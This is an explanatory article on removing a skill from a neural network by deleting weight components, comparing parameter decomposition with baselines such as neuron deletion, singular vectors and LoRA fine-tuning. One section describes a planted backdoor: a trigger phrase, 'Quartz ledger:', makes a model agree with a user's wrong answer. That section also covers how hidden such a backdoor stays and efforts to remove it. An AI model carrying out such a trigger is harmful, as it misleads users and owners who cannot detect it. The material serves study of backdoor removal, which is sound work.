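# Removing a skill from a neural network by deleting weight components: how it compares with simple baselines

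## What does it mean to remove a skill by deleting part of a network's weights?

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Deleting part of those weights is one way to remove a single skill, such as translation or finishing a particular line of code, while the rest of the network keeps working. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have devised several ways to split the weights into parts for this purpose. If the parts add up to the original weights, each one is called a weight component. Some of these splits take a lot of computation to find, and few experiments have directly tested whether they remove skills better than simpler methods, such as deleting a few neurons or briefly retraining the model.

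### Matrices, neurons and rank-one parts

Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design used in today's language models. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, its activations, which passes through a series of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying that list by a weight matrix, a rectangular grid of weights. If x is the incoming list and W is the matrix, the outgoing list is Wx. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a language model with 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Even in this model, one of the larger matrices has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, or about 2.4 million weights.

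A neuron is a unit in a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that works on each token separately. (The other part, attention, moves information between tokens.) A feed-forward layer has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, and each neuron has one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The neuron's activation depends on how well the incoming list of numbers matches its row. The neuron then adds its column to the output, in proportion to its activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the view of the row as a "key" and the column as a "value". The layer's output is then a weighted sum of the values, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) spells out. Some papers use the opposite convention, with rows and columns swapped.

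The simplest kind of matrix has rank one. It is the product of two lists of numbers, u and v, written uvᵀ, and its entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ. Applied to an input x, it gives (uvᵀ)x = u(v·x). The number v·x measures how much of the pattern v the input contains, and the output is always the pattern u scaled by that number.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) can be split by columns into a part with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0) and a part with rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). If W is the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, this split gives one part per neuron.

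One can also split W by its singular vectors. Any matrix can be written as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the directions read are perpendicular to one another, the directions written are too, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes each singular value as the strength with which the matrix maps the direction read to the direction written. In the example, the larger part has both rows equal to (1.5, 1.5), and the smaller has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

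A matrix can be split into more parts than it has rows. For example, W is also the sum of three rank-one matrices: one that copies the first number, one that copies the second, and a shared part whose rows are both (1, 1).

To delete a part is to subtract it from W. The choice of split decides what the deletion does:

| Part deleted from W | Rows that remain | Output for input (1, 0) | Output for input (1, −1) |
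|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| First column | (0, 1), (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, −2) |
| Larger singular part | (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) |
| Shared part of the three-way split | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

On the input (1, −1), two of the deletions change nothing because the deleted parts read the direction (1, 1), which this input doesn't contain. Researchers who delete weight components hope to find similar parts for a real skill, with a read direction that is present when a task requires the skill and absent otherwise.

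Researchers call deleting a part ablation, and they also use the word for scaling a part down. For example, *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) multiplies each singular part by an adjustable number between 0 (deleted) and 1 (unchanged).

The three-way split of the toy matrix was arbitrary, but splitting a real network requires a procedure. Bushnaq and colleagues use parameter decomposition. They train a set of rank-one parts, called subcomponents, so that the parts add up to the original weights and only a few of them matter on any given input. Their 24 matrices yielded roughly 10,000 subcomponents that are actually used, of which about 205 matter at a typical position in a text.

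Subtracting one model's weights from another's also gives a weight component. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and the new weights minus the old ones are what it added. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains an addition to each matrix. The addition is a sum of only a few rank-one matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train.

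### Why one neuron often serves several skills

Neurons seldom have only one job, so a skill such as translation is hard to remove cleanly by deleting individual neurons. This is the main reason to look for other ways to split up a network. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows one that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron that may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Deleting that neuron to make the model forget cities would probably damage its handling of dates.

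The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in very small networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where each dimension is one number in its list of activations. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so five features in a plane must overlap, and reading one picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as most features are absent most of the time.

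Superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular features also produce them if the features lie at an angle to the neuron axes. If the features are perpendicular and only rotated, some split of the weights into perpendicular parts could isolate each one for deletion. Singular vectors are a candidate for that split and take very little computation. If there are more features than dimensions, no set of perpendicular directions can match them all, so one needs a split with more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which parameter decomposition allows. Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so one cannot look up which case applies.

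### What people try to remove, and how they measure it

Unlearning is the broadest of the tasks. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as removing specific knowledge while preserving all other capabilities. The usual motives are privacy, copyright and safety. Ideally, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the model then behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data.

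Erasing a memorised text is a narrower task. Python programmers type "import numpy as np" so often that language models memorise the ending. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tried to delete the "np" completion from a small model without changing anything else.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In an example from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and in which the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. If a user then suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model still answers Lima, unless the prompt starts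 with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour, and it is close to 1 in a working backdoor. Khilar's models still answer about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, so the owner has no reason to suspect a backdoor. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, define removing a backdoor as making the model answer triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent, without changing its ordinary behaviour.

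All of these tasks divide inputs into two sets. The target data are the inputs that require the unwanted skill, such as the prompt "import numpy as". The retained data are the inputs on which behaviour should stay the same, such as every other line of Python. Behaviour on the retained data is harder to test because, as Peleg and colleagues observe, these data include every fact unrelated to the target, and nobody can list them all.

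A side effect is a change in behaviour on retained data. Vigouroux and Sharkey found that some of the subcomponents behind the "np" completion are also active at the beginning of every line, so deleting them would change the model's predictions on much unrelated text. Side effects can also be unexpected. When Kim and colleagues removed a backdoor by deleting a single direction from the weights, the model became more likely to comply with harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions involved in refusing them.

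Cross-entropy is one of two measures of the model's output used throughout this work. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats, and the model's score is the average over all tokens. A true token given a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 nats, and one given 0.05 scores 3.0, so higher means worse prediction. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed scores 2.71 on text it had not seen, about what it would score if it gave every true token a probability of one in fifteen.

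*SCALPEL* (2026) tested the removal of 24 skills from a Llama model with about a billion weights. Its results show how perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, helps to tell a clean removal from a messy one. The edit against translation cut accuracy on that task from 82.5% to 57.5%, while perplexity barely changed, from 11.12 to 11.05. The edit against language generation cut accuracy by a similar amount, from 100% to 77.8%, but it damaged much more than the intended skill, raising perplexity to 50.60 (a rise in cross-entropy from 2.41 to 3.92 nats).

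KL divergence compares the edited model's predictions with the original model's, without using the true text. If p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the edited model's, the KL divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens. Suppose the original model gives "np" a probability of 0.9 and "pd" 0.1. An edit that changes these to 0.88 and 0.12 has a KL divergence of about 0.002, while one that changes them to 0.5 each has a KL divergence of 0.37. On retained data, the value should be near zero.

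KL divergence is a stricter test of side effects than average cross-entropy. An edit can improve the prediction of some tokens and worsen that of others with little change in average cross-entropy, but KL divergence is never negative, so the changes can't cancel out. A few badly damaged tokens can still have little effect on an average over thousands of untouched ones, which is why Vigouroux and Sharkey also look at the 99th percentile. A high KL divergence on target data is harder to interpret because it shows only that the edit changed the output, and a model that has started producing gibberish would also have a high KL divergence.

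### Why people make these edits, and why they need a baseline

Some people make these edits because they want the edited model, such as one without a backdoor or copyrighted text. Others want to test a claim about how the network works. If a component is a mechanism, meaning a part of the network that carries out one identifiable piece of its computation, then deleting it should remove that piece and leave the rest alone. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the work by Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom are at Goodfire, argues similarly that if the subcomponents have isolated the model's true mechanisms, they should permit clean, targeted changes.

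When the purpose is practical, deleting weights needs to be compared with a baseline (a simpler method given the same task). Fine-tuning can also suppress a skill, it requires no theory of how the network works internally, and the tools for it are widely available. Even if an edit removes a backdoor, a user choosing between methods needs to know whether an hour of fine-tuning with LoRA would have removed it with fewer side effects.

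The scientific purpose needs a baseline because an edit can succeed in the wrong place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested the assumption, common in earlier work, that a successful edit confirms localisation, the identification of the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) picked 24 attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) at random and searched for the best possible edit to each one alone. Editing any one of five of these heads worked as well as editing 16 heads at once, yet none of the five scored highly on the probing test meant to identify relevant heads. If a researcher had started with one of those five and a theory about why it mattered, the successful edit would have seemed to confirm the theory.

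Those edits could write anything they liked into the chosen head, however, and a deletion has much less freedom, since it can only take away what is already there. Random deletions may therefore fail where random edits succeed. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which they did. A classifier had learned to guess people's professions from their gender, and a human annotator deleted 55 internal features that seemed to have nothing to do with profession. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Deleting 55 features at random left it at 24.4%. (The features were patterns in the activations, not parts of the weights, so the case illustrates the control and says nothing about weight components.)

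The opposite failure also occurs, when weights carry a trace of a backdoor that does not depend on them. Khilar could identify one of the trigger's tokens from the changes that fine-tuning had made to certain early weights, which suggested that the backdoor was localised there. But restoring all of those weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the edit. A practical edit should be compared with the easiest method that gets the same result, usually some form of fine-tuning. An edit used to support a claim about mechanisms should be compared with deletions of similar size among parts that nobody considers special, such as single neurons, singular vectors or components picked at random. An edit may well do worse than fine-tuning but better than these other deletions. It is then a poor tool, but still some evidence that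 the component does what its discoverers say it does.

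## How are weight components found, and what does their training already guarantee?

Parameter decomposition finds subcomponents by trial deletion. Training repeatedly deletes or scales down many combinations of subcomponents, measures how much the network's output changes, and adjusts the subcomponents so that removing an idle one doesn't change the output. If someone later deletes a subcomponent and sees few side effects, the experiment partly repeats a test used in training. How much the result adds depends on the details of that training.

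### Masks and causal importance

The procedure starts with a trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and a large sample of the kind of text it was trained on. It then trains the subcomponents and a separate network that estimates which of them matter at each token.

The subcomponents, written uᵢvᵢᵀ, seldom add up to exactly the original matrix W, and the difference is the residual component, Δ. During training, the program puts the following matrix in place of W:

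W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ

Each m is a mask, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of its part remains. If every mask is 1, W′ equals W, because Δ is the difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents.

Each subcomponent has a causal importance gᵢ, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the network needs it on the current input, which sets the lowest value its mask can take. The mask is mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ, where rᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1, so the mask lies between gᵢ and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays whole. If the importance is 0.3, at least 30% of the subcomponent remains, and if it is 0, the program may remove any amount. The residual component always has an importance of 0. The scores change from token to token, so a subcomponent that stays whole at one token can be removed entirely at the next.

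In the three-way split of the toy matrix, the shared part does nothing on the input (1, −1), so its importance should be 0, and the two copying parts should each have an importance of 1. On (1, 0), the part that copies the second number does nothing, so its importance should be 0.

Idle parts have to be removable in any combination, not just all together. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one shifts the output by 5. Because the masks vary independently, both parts have to count as important.

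Measuring causal importance directly would require running the network once for every possible combination of deletions. Bushnaq and colleagues instead train a second transformer to predict it from the original network's activations. This transformer takes in 27,648 numbers per token, which are all the inputs to the 24 matrices, and outputs one score for each subcomponent. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the original network has.

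### What the training penalises

Training minimises a loss, a single number that adds up everything one wants to avoid. In the 2026 version it has five terms:

| Loss term | What makes it large | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | The output changes when the masks take random permitted values | Idle parts are removable in typical combinations |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The output changes under the most damaging permitted masks that an optimiser can find | Idle parts are removable in bad combinations too |
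| Importance minimality | Many subcomponents have an importance above 0 on the same token | Few parts account for each output |
| Frequency minimality | A subcomponent is important on a large share of tokens | Unrelated jobs go to separate parts |
| Residual size | Δ contains large weights | The subcomponents nearly add up to W by themselves |

The two reconstruction terms measure the change in output by KL divergence, and they conflict with the importance-minimality penalty. If every importance were 1, no mask could vary and reconstruction would be nearly perfect, but the penalty would be very large. Setting every importance to 0 would remove the penalty but let the masks vary enough to severely damage the output. Training therefore keeps a subcomponent's importance high only where lowering it would increase the reconstruction loss by more than it reduced the penalty.

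The importance penalty is the sum of the importances gᵢ, each raised to a power p. Training starts at p = 2, which makes the optimisation easier, and gradually lowers p to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty at p = 2 but about 0.4 at p = 0.4, so pushing it to zero becomes worthwhile as p falls.

Frequency minimality deals with a case that the importance penalty misses. Suppose one rank-one part does two unrelated jobs, each needed on a different quarter of all tokens. Splitting it into two parts wouldn't reduce the importance penalty, because together they would be active on just as many tokens. The frequency term grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a part is important, so a part that is active half the time is penalized more than two parts that are each active a quarter of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this problem in some subcomponents,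 which seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on whether v·x was strongly positive or strongly negative.

### From gradients to adversarial masks

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) tested the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, on three kinds of toy network. The paper illustrates the aim with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in one mechanism, spread over many neurons and several layers. Deleting that mechanism should change the output only on inputs that require the fact.

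In this version, every component had as many weights as the whole network. For each input, the program used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered. It kept the k components with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce the network's output without the others. Two more loss terms pushed the components to add up to the original weights and to have low rank.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried to fix three faults in this design in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025). First, a hundred components took up a hundred times as much memory as the network itself. Second, the user had to choose k, the number of active components, without any way of knowing the right value for a real network, and the method worked only in a narrow range of settings. Third, the method relied on gradients, which are a poor guide to deletion because a gradient measures the effect of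 a tiny change and extrapolates. If a model gives the next token a probability of 99.99%, a tiny change in the weights hardly moves that probability, even when deleting the whole component would change the prediction.

The stochastic version replaced the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents. For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Learned importance scores replaced the fixed k, so the number of active subcomponents can differ from input to input. The stochastic version also used real trial deletions with random masks instead of gradients. On a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions, it recovered all five mechanisms in the right directions and within 1% of their true size, on average, while the attribution-based version made them about 10% too small.

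Random masks were too lenient a test for language models. Suppose that 10,000 idle subcomponents each push some output up or down by 0.01, half of them in each direction. Deleting a random half typically shifts the output by about 0.5, because most of the pushes cancel, but deleting only those that push upwards shifts it by 50. A random search will almost never find that combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of their language model on random masks alone, they could find permitted masks that reproduced the model's output worse than chance.

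The adversarial version, which Bushnaq and colleagues published on 5 May 2026, therefore adds adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser adjusts the masks to do as much damage as possible within the permitted range. Training then updates the subcomponents and importance scores to reduce the damage, and the optimiser searches for new weak points. This cycle repeats for 400,000 training steps.

However, an unlimited search for damaging masks would be too strict. Even if the 10,000 small pushes were harmless noise that differs on every input, a search tuned to a single input would always find a bad combination. Someone who edits a model makes one deletion and applies it to all text, so the combinations to worry about are those that do damage across many inputs. In training, the optimiser carries its choices over from one batch of texts to the next, so it can't easily tune them to any particular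 text. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the finished decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same choices for a whole batch.

### The model decomposed in 2026

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer that they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They split up 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the network's 67 million weights. They did not decompose the rest, which are in the tables that turn tokens into activations and activations back into predictions.

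The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and training left 9,972 in use. In four other runs that allowed between half and four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). This is reassuring, because a method that could keep producing narrower subcomponents would have used more of them when more were allowed.

How well the subcomponents replace the model depends on which ones are kept. Removing the residual component, Δ, and keeping every subcomponent whole raises the cross-entropy only from 2.71 nats to 2.72, so Δ contributes very little. Random masks raise it to 2.84. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 at each token raises it to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

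Adversarial masks do far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Masking some combinations of supposedly idle parts therefore still ruins the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust to such masks a decomposition needs to be. They suggest requiring only that it withstand the deletions people are likely to make. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to delete a handful of parts, but it leaves open how to check whether a decomposition meets the requirement.

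Sources disagree about how well the method will work on larger models. *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post that announced the work, called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a different way to decompose weights, claims that on larger models the adversarial method produces parts that nobody can interpret and that are poorly suited to editing.

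### Decomposing only the part that matters

Someone who wants to remove one skill doesn't need a decomposition of everything else, so the obvious shortcut is to run the method on target data alone. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic version to GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and one saying that Tiger Woods plays golf. The result had 96 active subcomponents.

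Target data alone don't determine how a part behaves on other data. Suppose the target data only ever produce the input (1, 0). A part that reads the direction (1, 0) and a part that reads (1, 100) respond to it identically, so training on these data can't distinguish them. On the input (0, 1), the first part outputs nothing, while the second outputs 100 times its write direction. Requiring the parts to add up to W doesn't prevent this, because another part can read (0, −100) and cancel the excess. That part is inactive on the target data, so training doesn't penalize it. The cancellation works only while both parts are present, so deleting either one causes a large error on text unrelated to the target.

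Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, and a few sentences cover only a small part of that space. The subcomponents are arbitrary in every other direction. Christensen and Smith warn that training can also write new computation into the parts that the target sentences leave unused, building a smaller circuit that the original model doesn't contain. To make this harder, they masked only a random selection of layers at a time, so that the new parts had to work alongside the model's original weights.

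Vigouroux and Sharkey fix the problem with a second stream of data. Each step of their targeted parameter decomposition uses one batch of target data and one batch of general text, and treats the residual component differently in each:

- On target data, an optimiser sets the mask on Δ anywhere from 0 to 1 to do as much damage as it can. Δ is therefore unreliable, and the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it, using as few active parts as possible.
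- On general text, Δ is always fully present, while the masks on the subcomponents take random values between their importance and 1.

The importance penalty applies to both streams, but Δ is exempt from it. If a mechanism is active only on general text, keeping it in a subcomponent incurs the penalty, so training moves it to Δ. If a part reads (1, 100), then on general text either its mask now varies and disturbs the output, or its importance rises and is penalised. Training therefore pushes it towards reading (1, 0).

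The residual component holds most of the network in a targeted decomposition, whereas in a full one it is a small remainder that should contain nothing of interest. The advantage of the targeted method is that it needs less computation. For code in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, it took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

### Deleting a part where it is idle

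Bushnaq and colleagues hope that one could, for example, erase some of a model's knowledge of biology by deleting subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology, while the model behaves as before on all other texts. Training pushes directly towards this outcome because, wherever a subcomponent has an importance of 0, training has already tried removing it in combination with many others and adjusted the subcomponents to undo any resulting change.

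The training is therefore part of the reason that side effects on such text are small. Small side effects show that the training worked, which isn't guaranteed, but they are weaker evidence that the subcomponent is a real mechanism than the same result would be for a part found without this training. Such parts include neurons, singular vectors and components derived from the curvature of the loss (how sharply it rises as the weights change). The source of the advantage doesn't matter to someone who only wants an edit with few side effects.

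The guarantee is also approximate. At the end of training, the average KL divergence was still 0.24 under random masks and 0.93 under adversarial ones. For comparison, cutting the probability of "np" from 0.9 to 0.5 in the earlier example gave 0.37. The random and adversarial masks scale down thousands of parts at once, so deleting two or three should do much less harm. But the training covers only text like that in the Pile, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a language or file format that the Pile hardly contains.

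The main gap is that training removes a part only at tokens where its importance is low, whereas an editor who subtracts it from the weights removes it everywhere, including on retained data that need it. One subcomponent in the decomposed model helps each token attend to the previous token, and it matters at 96.7% of positions. Deleting it would probably affect nearly everything the model does, and the training doesn't penalize that. Side effects therefore depend largely on how often the retained data use the deleted part, which an editor can check in advance from the importance scores.

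### Deleting a part where it is active

No term in the loss measures the effect of removing an active subcomponent from the intact network. A high importance score suggests that the network needs the subcomponent, since training penalizes high scores. But the score comes from runs with many other subcomponents already scaled down. In the intact network, one of those may be able to do the same job.

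Suppose a network has two mechanisms that can each complete a phrase on their own. The importance penalty favours marking one as active and the other as idle. No choice of masks reveals the mistake, because the active mechanism still works however much of the idle one is removed. If someone then deletes the active mechanism, the network still completes the phrase using the other one.

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy transformer with this redundancy. They trained it to copy a number while switching off its two attention layers at random, but never both at once, so that each layer learned to do the task alone. To look for hidden duplicates, they deleted each subcomponent from the full network and, separately, from a reduced network containing only the active parts. If the deletion harms performance only in the reduced network, something outside it must be able to compensate. The test showed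 that the decomposition of the toy model had missed many attention subcomponents. It gave some signs of the same problem in their decomposition for CSS, but none for the completions "np" and "pd". The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so the absence of signs is weak evidence that nothing was missed. Full decompositions can have the same problem, but a targeted one leaves the duplicate in Δ, where it is unlikely to be found.

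The training also doesn't match subcomponents to skills that a person would name. A subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix, and many mechanisms are larger than that. In one toy network, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that needed 50 dimensions. The training split it into 50 subcomponents, which were active together on almost every input. Each one means little by itself, because countless other sets of 50 add up to the same matrix. Even in less extreme cases, runs that differ only in their random starting values find subcomponents that only partly match.

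Researchers can try to assemble larger mechanisms afterwards by grouping subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues' grouping method misses subcomponents that work together across different tokens, as those in attention layers often do. Even a very small skill can involve a large group. They needed 162 subcomponents to account for the model's prediction that a closing bracket might follow "< u", and many of the subcomponents involved in closing brackets also do general work, such as passing on information about the previous token.

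Conversely, several mechanisms sometimes end up in a single subcomponent. If two parts of the same matrix are always active together on the target data, and in constant proportion, a targeted decomposition can merge them without increasing its training loss. The prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" activate at least 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition of the four-layer model. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model with those two prompts as the target data, they found 77. The number of parts a skill divides into therefore depends on the researcher's choice of examples as well as on the network.

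## What makes a comparison with a simple baseline fair?

A comparison is fair if both methods get the same task and resources, so that any difference in the results comes from what the researcher wants to test. For weight components, that is usually how the weights are split, since subcomponents might separate two skills that neurons and singular vectors mix together. A matrix with four weights is enough to show how this can happen, and why fine-tuning is harder to beat than deleting other components.

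### A matrix with two skills

Suppose a network stores two skills in the matrix W with rows (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8). Skill 1 reads v₁ = (1, 0) and writes u₁ = (1, 1). Skill 2 reads v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and writes u₂ = (1, −1). W is the sum of u₁v₁ᵀ, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and u₂v₂ᵀ, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8).

The input (1, −0.75) uses only skill 1, since v₁·x is 1 and v₂·x is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The input (0, 1.25) uses only skill 2, since v₁·x is 0 and v₂·x is 1. If the task is to remove skill 1, (1, −0.75) is the target data and (0, 1.25) is the retained data. A perfect edit changes the target output to (0, 0) and keeps the retained output at (1, −1).

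| Edit to W | Rows that remain | Target output | Retained output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 0.8), (0.4, −0.8) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Delete u₁v₁ᵀ | (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Delete row 1 (also the larger singular part) | (0, 0), (0.4, −0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Delete row 2 (also the smaller singular part) | (1.6, 0.8), (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Delete column 1 | (0, 0.8), (0, −0.8) | (−0.6, 0.6) | (1, −1) |

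Deleting u₁v₁ᵀ is the perfect edit. If W is the first matrix of a feed-forward layer, deleting a row means deleting a neuron, and deleting either row removes half of each skill's output. Deleting a singular component does no better here, because the two rows of W are perpendicular and are therefore also its singular components. No singular split could have matched the two skills, since v₁ and v₂ are not perpendicular.

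If W is the second matrix, deleting a neuron means deleting a column. Deleting column 1 leaves the retained output exact, but the target input now produces a weaker, reversed version of skill 2's output. Someone who checked only for side effects would miss this.

The example is as favourable to components as possible, because each skill has rank one and the editor already knows the right split, but fine-tuning can still match the result. *SCALPEL* writes the result of LoRA as W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are the trained matrices, r is the rank and α is a fixed scale. At rank one, training can make the added term equal to −u₁v₁ᵀ. A rank-one LoRA can likewise reproduce the deletion of any subcomponent from the matrix it is applied to. A component edit can therefore beat fine-tuning only if it takes less data to find or generalises better to other text.

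The training data determine which edit fine-tuning finds. If they contain both inputs, only one change to W, −u₁v₁ᵀ, gives the right output on each. If they contain only the target input, infinitely many changes turn its output into (0, 0). The smallest of these subtracts a matrix whose rows are both (0.64, −0.48), which changes the retained output from (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.4). Fine-tuning therefore needs retained data that cover every input direction that matters, whereas a decomposition trained on general text has already used that information.

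### What each baseline rules out

The choice of baseline determines what beating it shows. When Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted subcomponents, they compared the result only with a decomposition trained on target data alone. This comparison tests whether including general text in the training data helps, but not whether deleting a few neurons would have worked as well.

One can delete neurons by running the model on target and retained data, scoring each neuron by how much more strongly it activates on the target data, and setting the highest-scoring ones to zero. If this works as well as deleting subcomponents, the neurons already separate the skill from the others and the decomposition was unnecessary.

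The score's comparison with retained data matters because some neurons are active on all text. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, apply the same idea to individual weights. To find the weights behind a model's coding ability, they multiply each weight by its gradient on code, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They select the highest-scoring weights, then exclude any that also score highly on Wikipedia articles.

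Deleting singular vectors means splitting each matrix by singular value decomposition, scoring each part by how strongly it responds to target data compared with retained data, and subtracting the parts with the highest scores. Like subcomponents, these parts have rank one and can spread over many neurons, so the baseline rules out the explanation that any rank-one split not tied to neurons would have worked as well. Bushnaq and colleagues liken their method to a singular value decomposition that also takes account of how each part affects later layers. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder version that deletes the smallest singular parts without scoring them, on the guess that models use those parts to recite memorised text and the large ones for more general work.

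Deleting the same number of parts at random tests whether any deletion of that size would have removed the skill. The random parts must also resemble the chosen ones in other ways. Kum and colleagues' random control takes the same number of weights from each matrix, with the same distribution of magnitudes, so neither the number of weights nor their size can explain a difference in results. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, the parts that Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) chose were all in feed-forward layers, so they also tested editing a random selection of feed-forward layers and editing all of them, to check whether any edit confined to those layers would have worked.

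Random controls should also be drawn from subcomponents that are active on the target data about as often as the chosen ones. A subcomponent picked at random from Bushnaq and colleagues' full decomposition matters at only about 2% of positions. Deleting ten of these would usually have no effect on a given piece of target text, so beating that baseline would prove little.

Selecting by keyword uses the same subcomponents and changes only how they are chosen. Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label 10,000 subcomponents in about eight words each, based on up to 30 excerpts in which the subcomponent was active and on the tokens that tended to occur there. To remove German, an editor can delete every subcomponent whose label contains the word "German", without scoring any of them on German text. If this works as well as a scored selection, the success can't be due to an elaborate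 search for the right subcomponents. If it fails where the scored selection succeeds, the labels are a poor guide to what deletion will do.

Comparing with fine-tuning tests whether the data alone are enough to find an equally good edit. The simplest version is gradient difference, which trains the model to raise its cross-entropy on target data while keeping it low on retained data. *SCALPEL* uses a gentler objective with a rank-two LoRA. It trains the model until it gives right and wrong answers equal probability, such as "bonjour" and "adios" as French for "hello". A penalty keeps the LoRA's output close to zero on general text.

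### The trade-off curve

Every method has a setting that controls the edit's strength, such as the number of parts to delete or the number of fine-tuning steps. Stronger edits usually remove more of the skill and cause more side effects. Suppose edit A raises cross-entropy by 3 nats on target data and 0.05 on retained data, while edit B raises it by 6 and 0.4. Neither is plainly better. But if users can accept a rise of only 0.1 nats on retained data, they must weaken B until it meets that limit. If B then raises cross-entropy on target data by only 2 nats, A is the better choice.

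A trade-off curve makes this comparison at every limit. It plots the rise on target data against the rise on retained data, with one point for each strength. For a deletion, the intermediate points come from subtracting only a fraction of the part. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do something similar for fine-tuning by averaging the weights from before and after unlearning until performance on retained data recovers. They first found that gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on target data, removed more knowledge, while a more cautious method called NPO (negative preference optimisation) preserved more. After they equalised retention, NPO was better overall.

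Researchers have set the limit in different ways:

- Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, allowed perplexity on generic sentences to rise by a factor of 1.2, which is 0.18 nats of cross-entropy.
- Merullo and colleagues adjusted three methods until their side effects were similar, with rises of between 0.17 and 0.21 nats.
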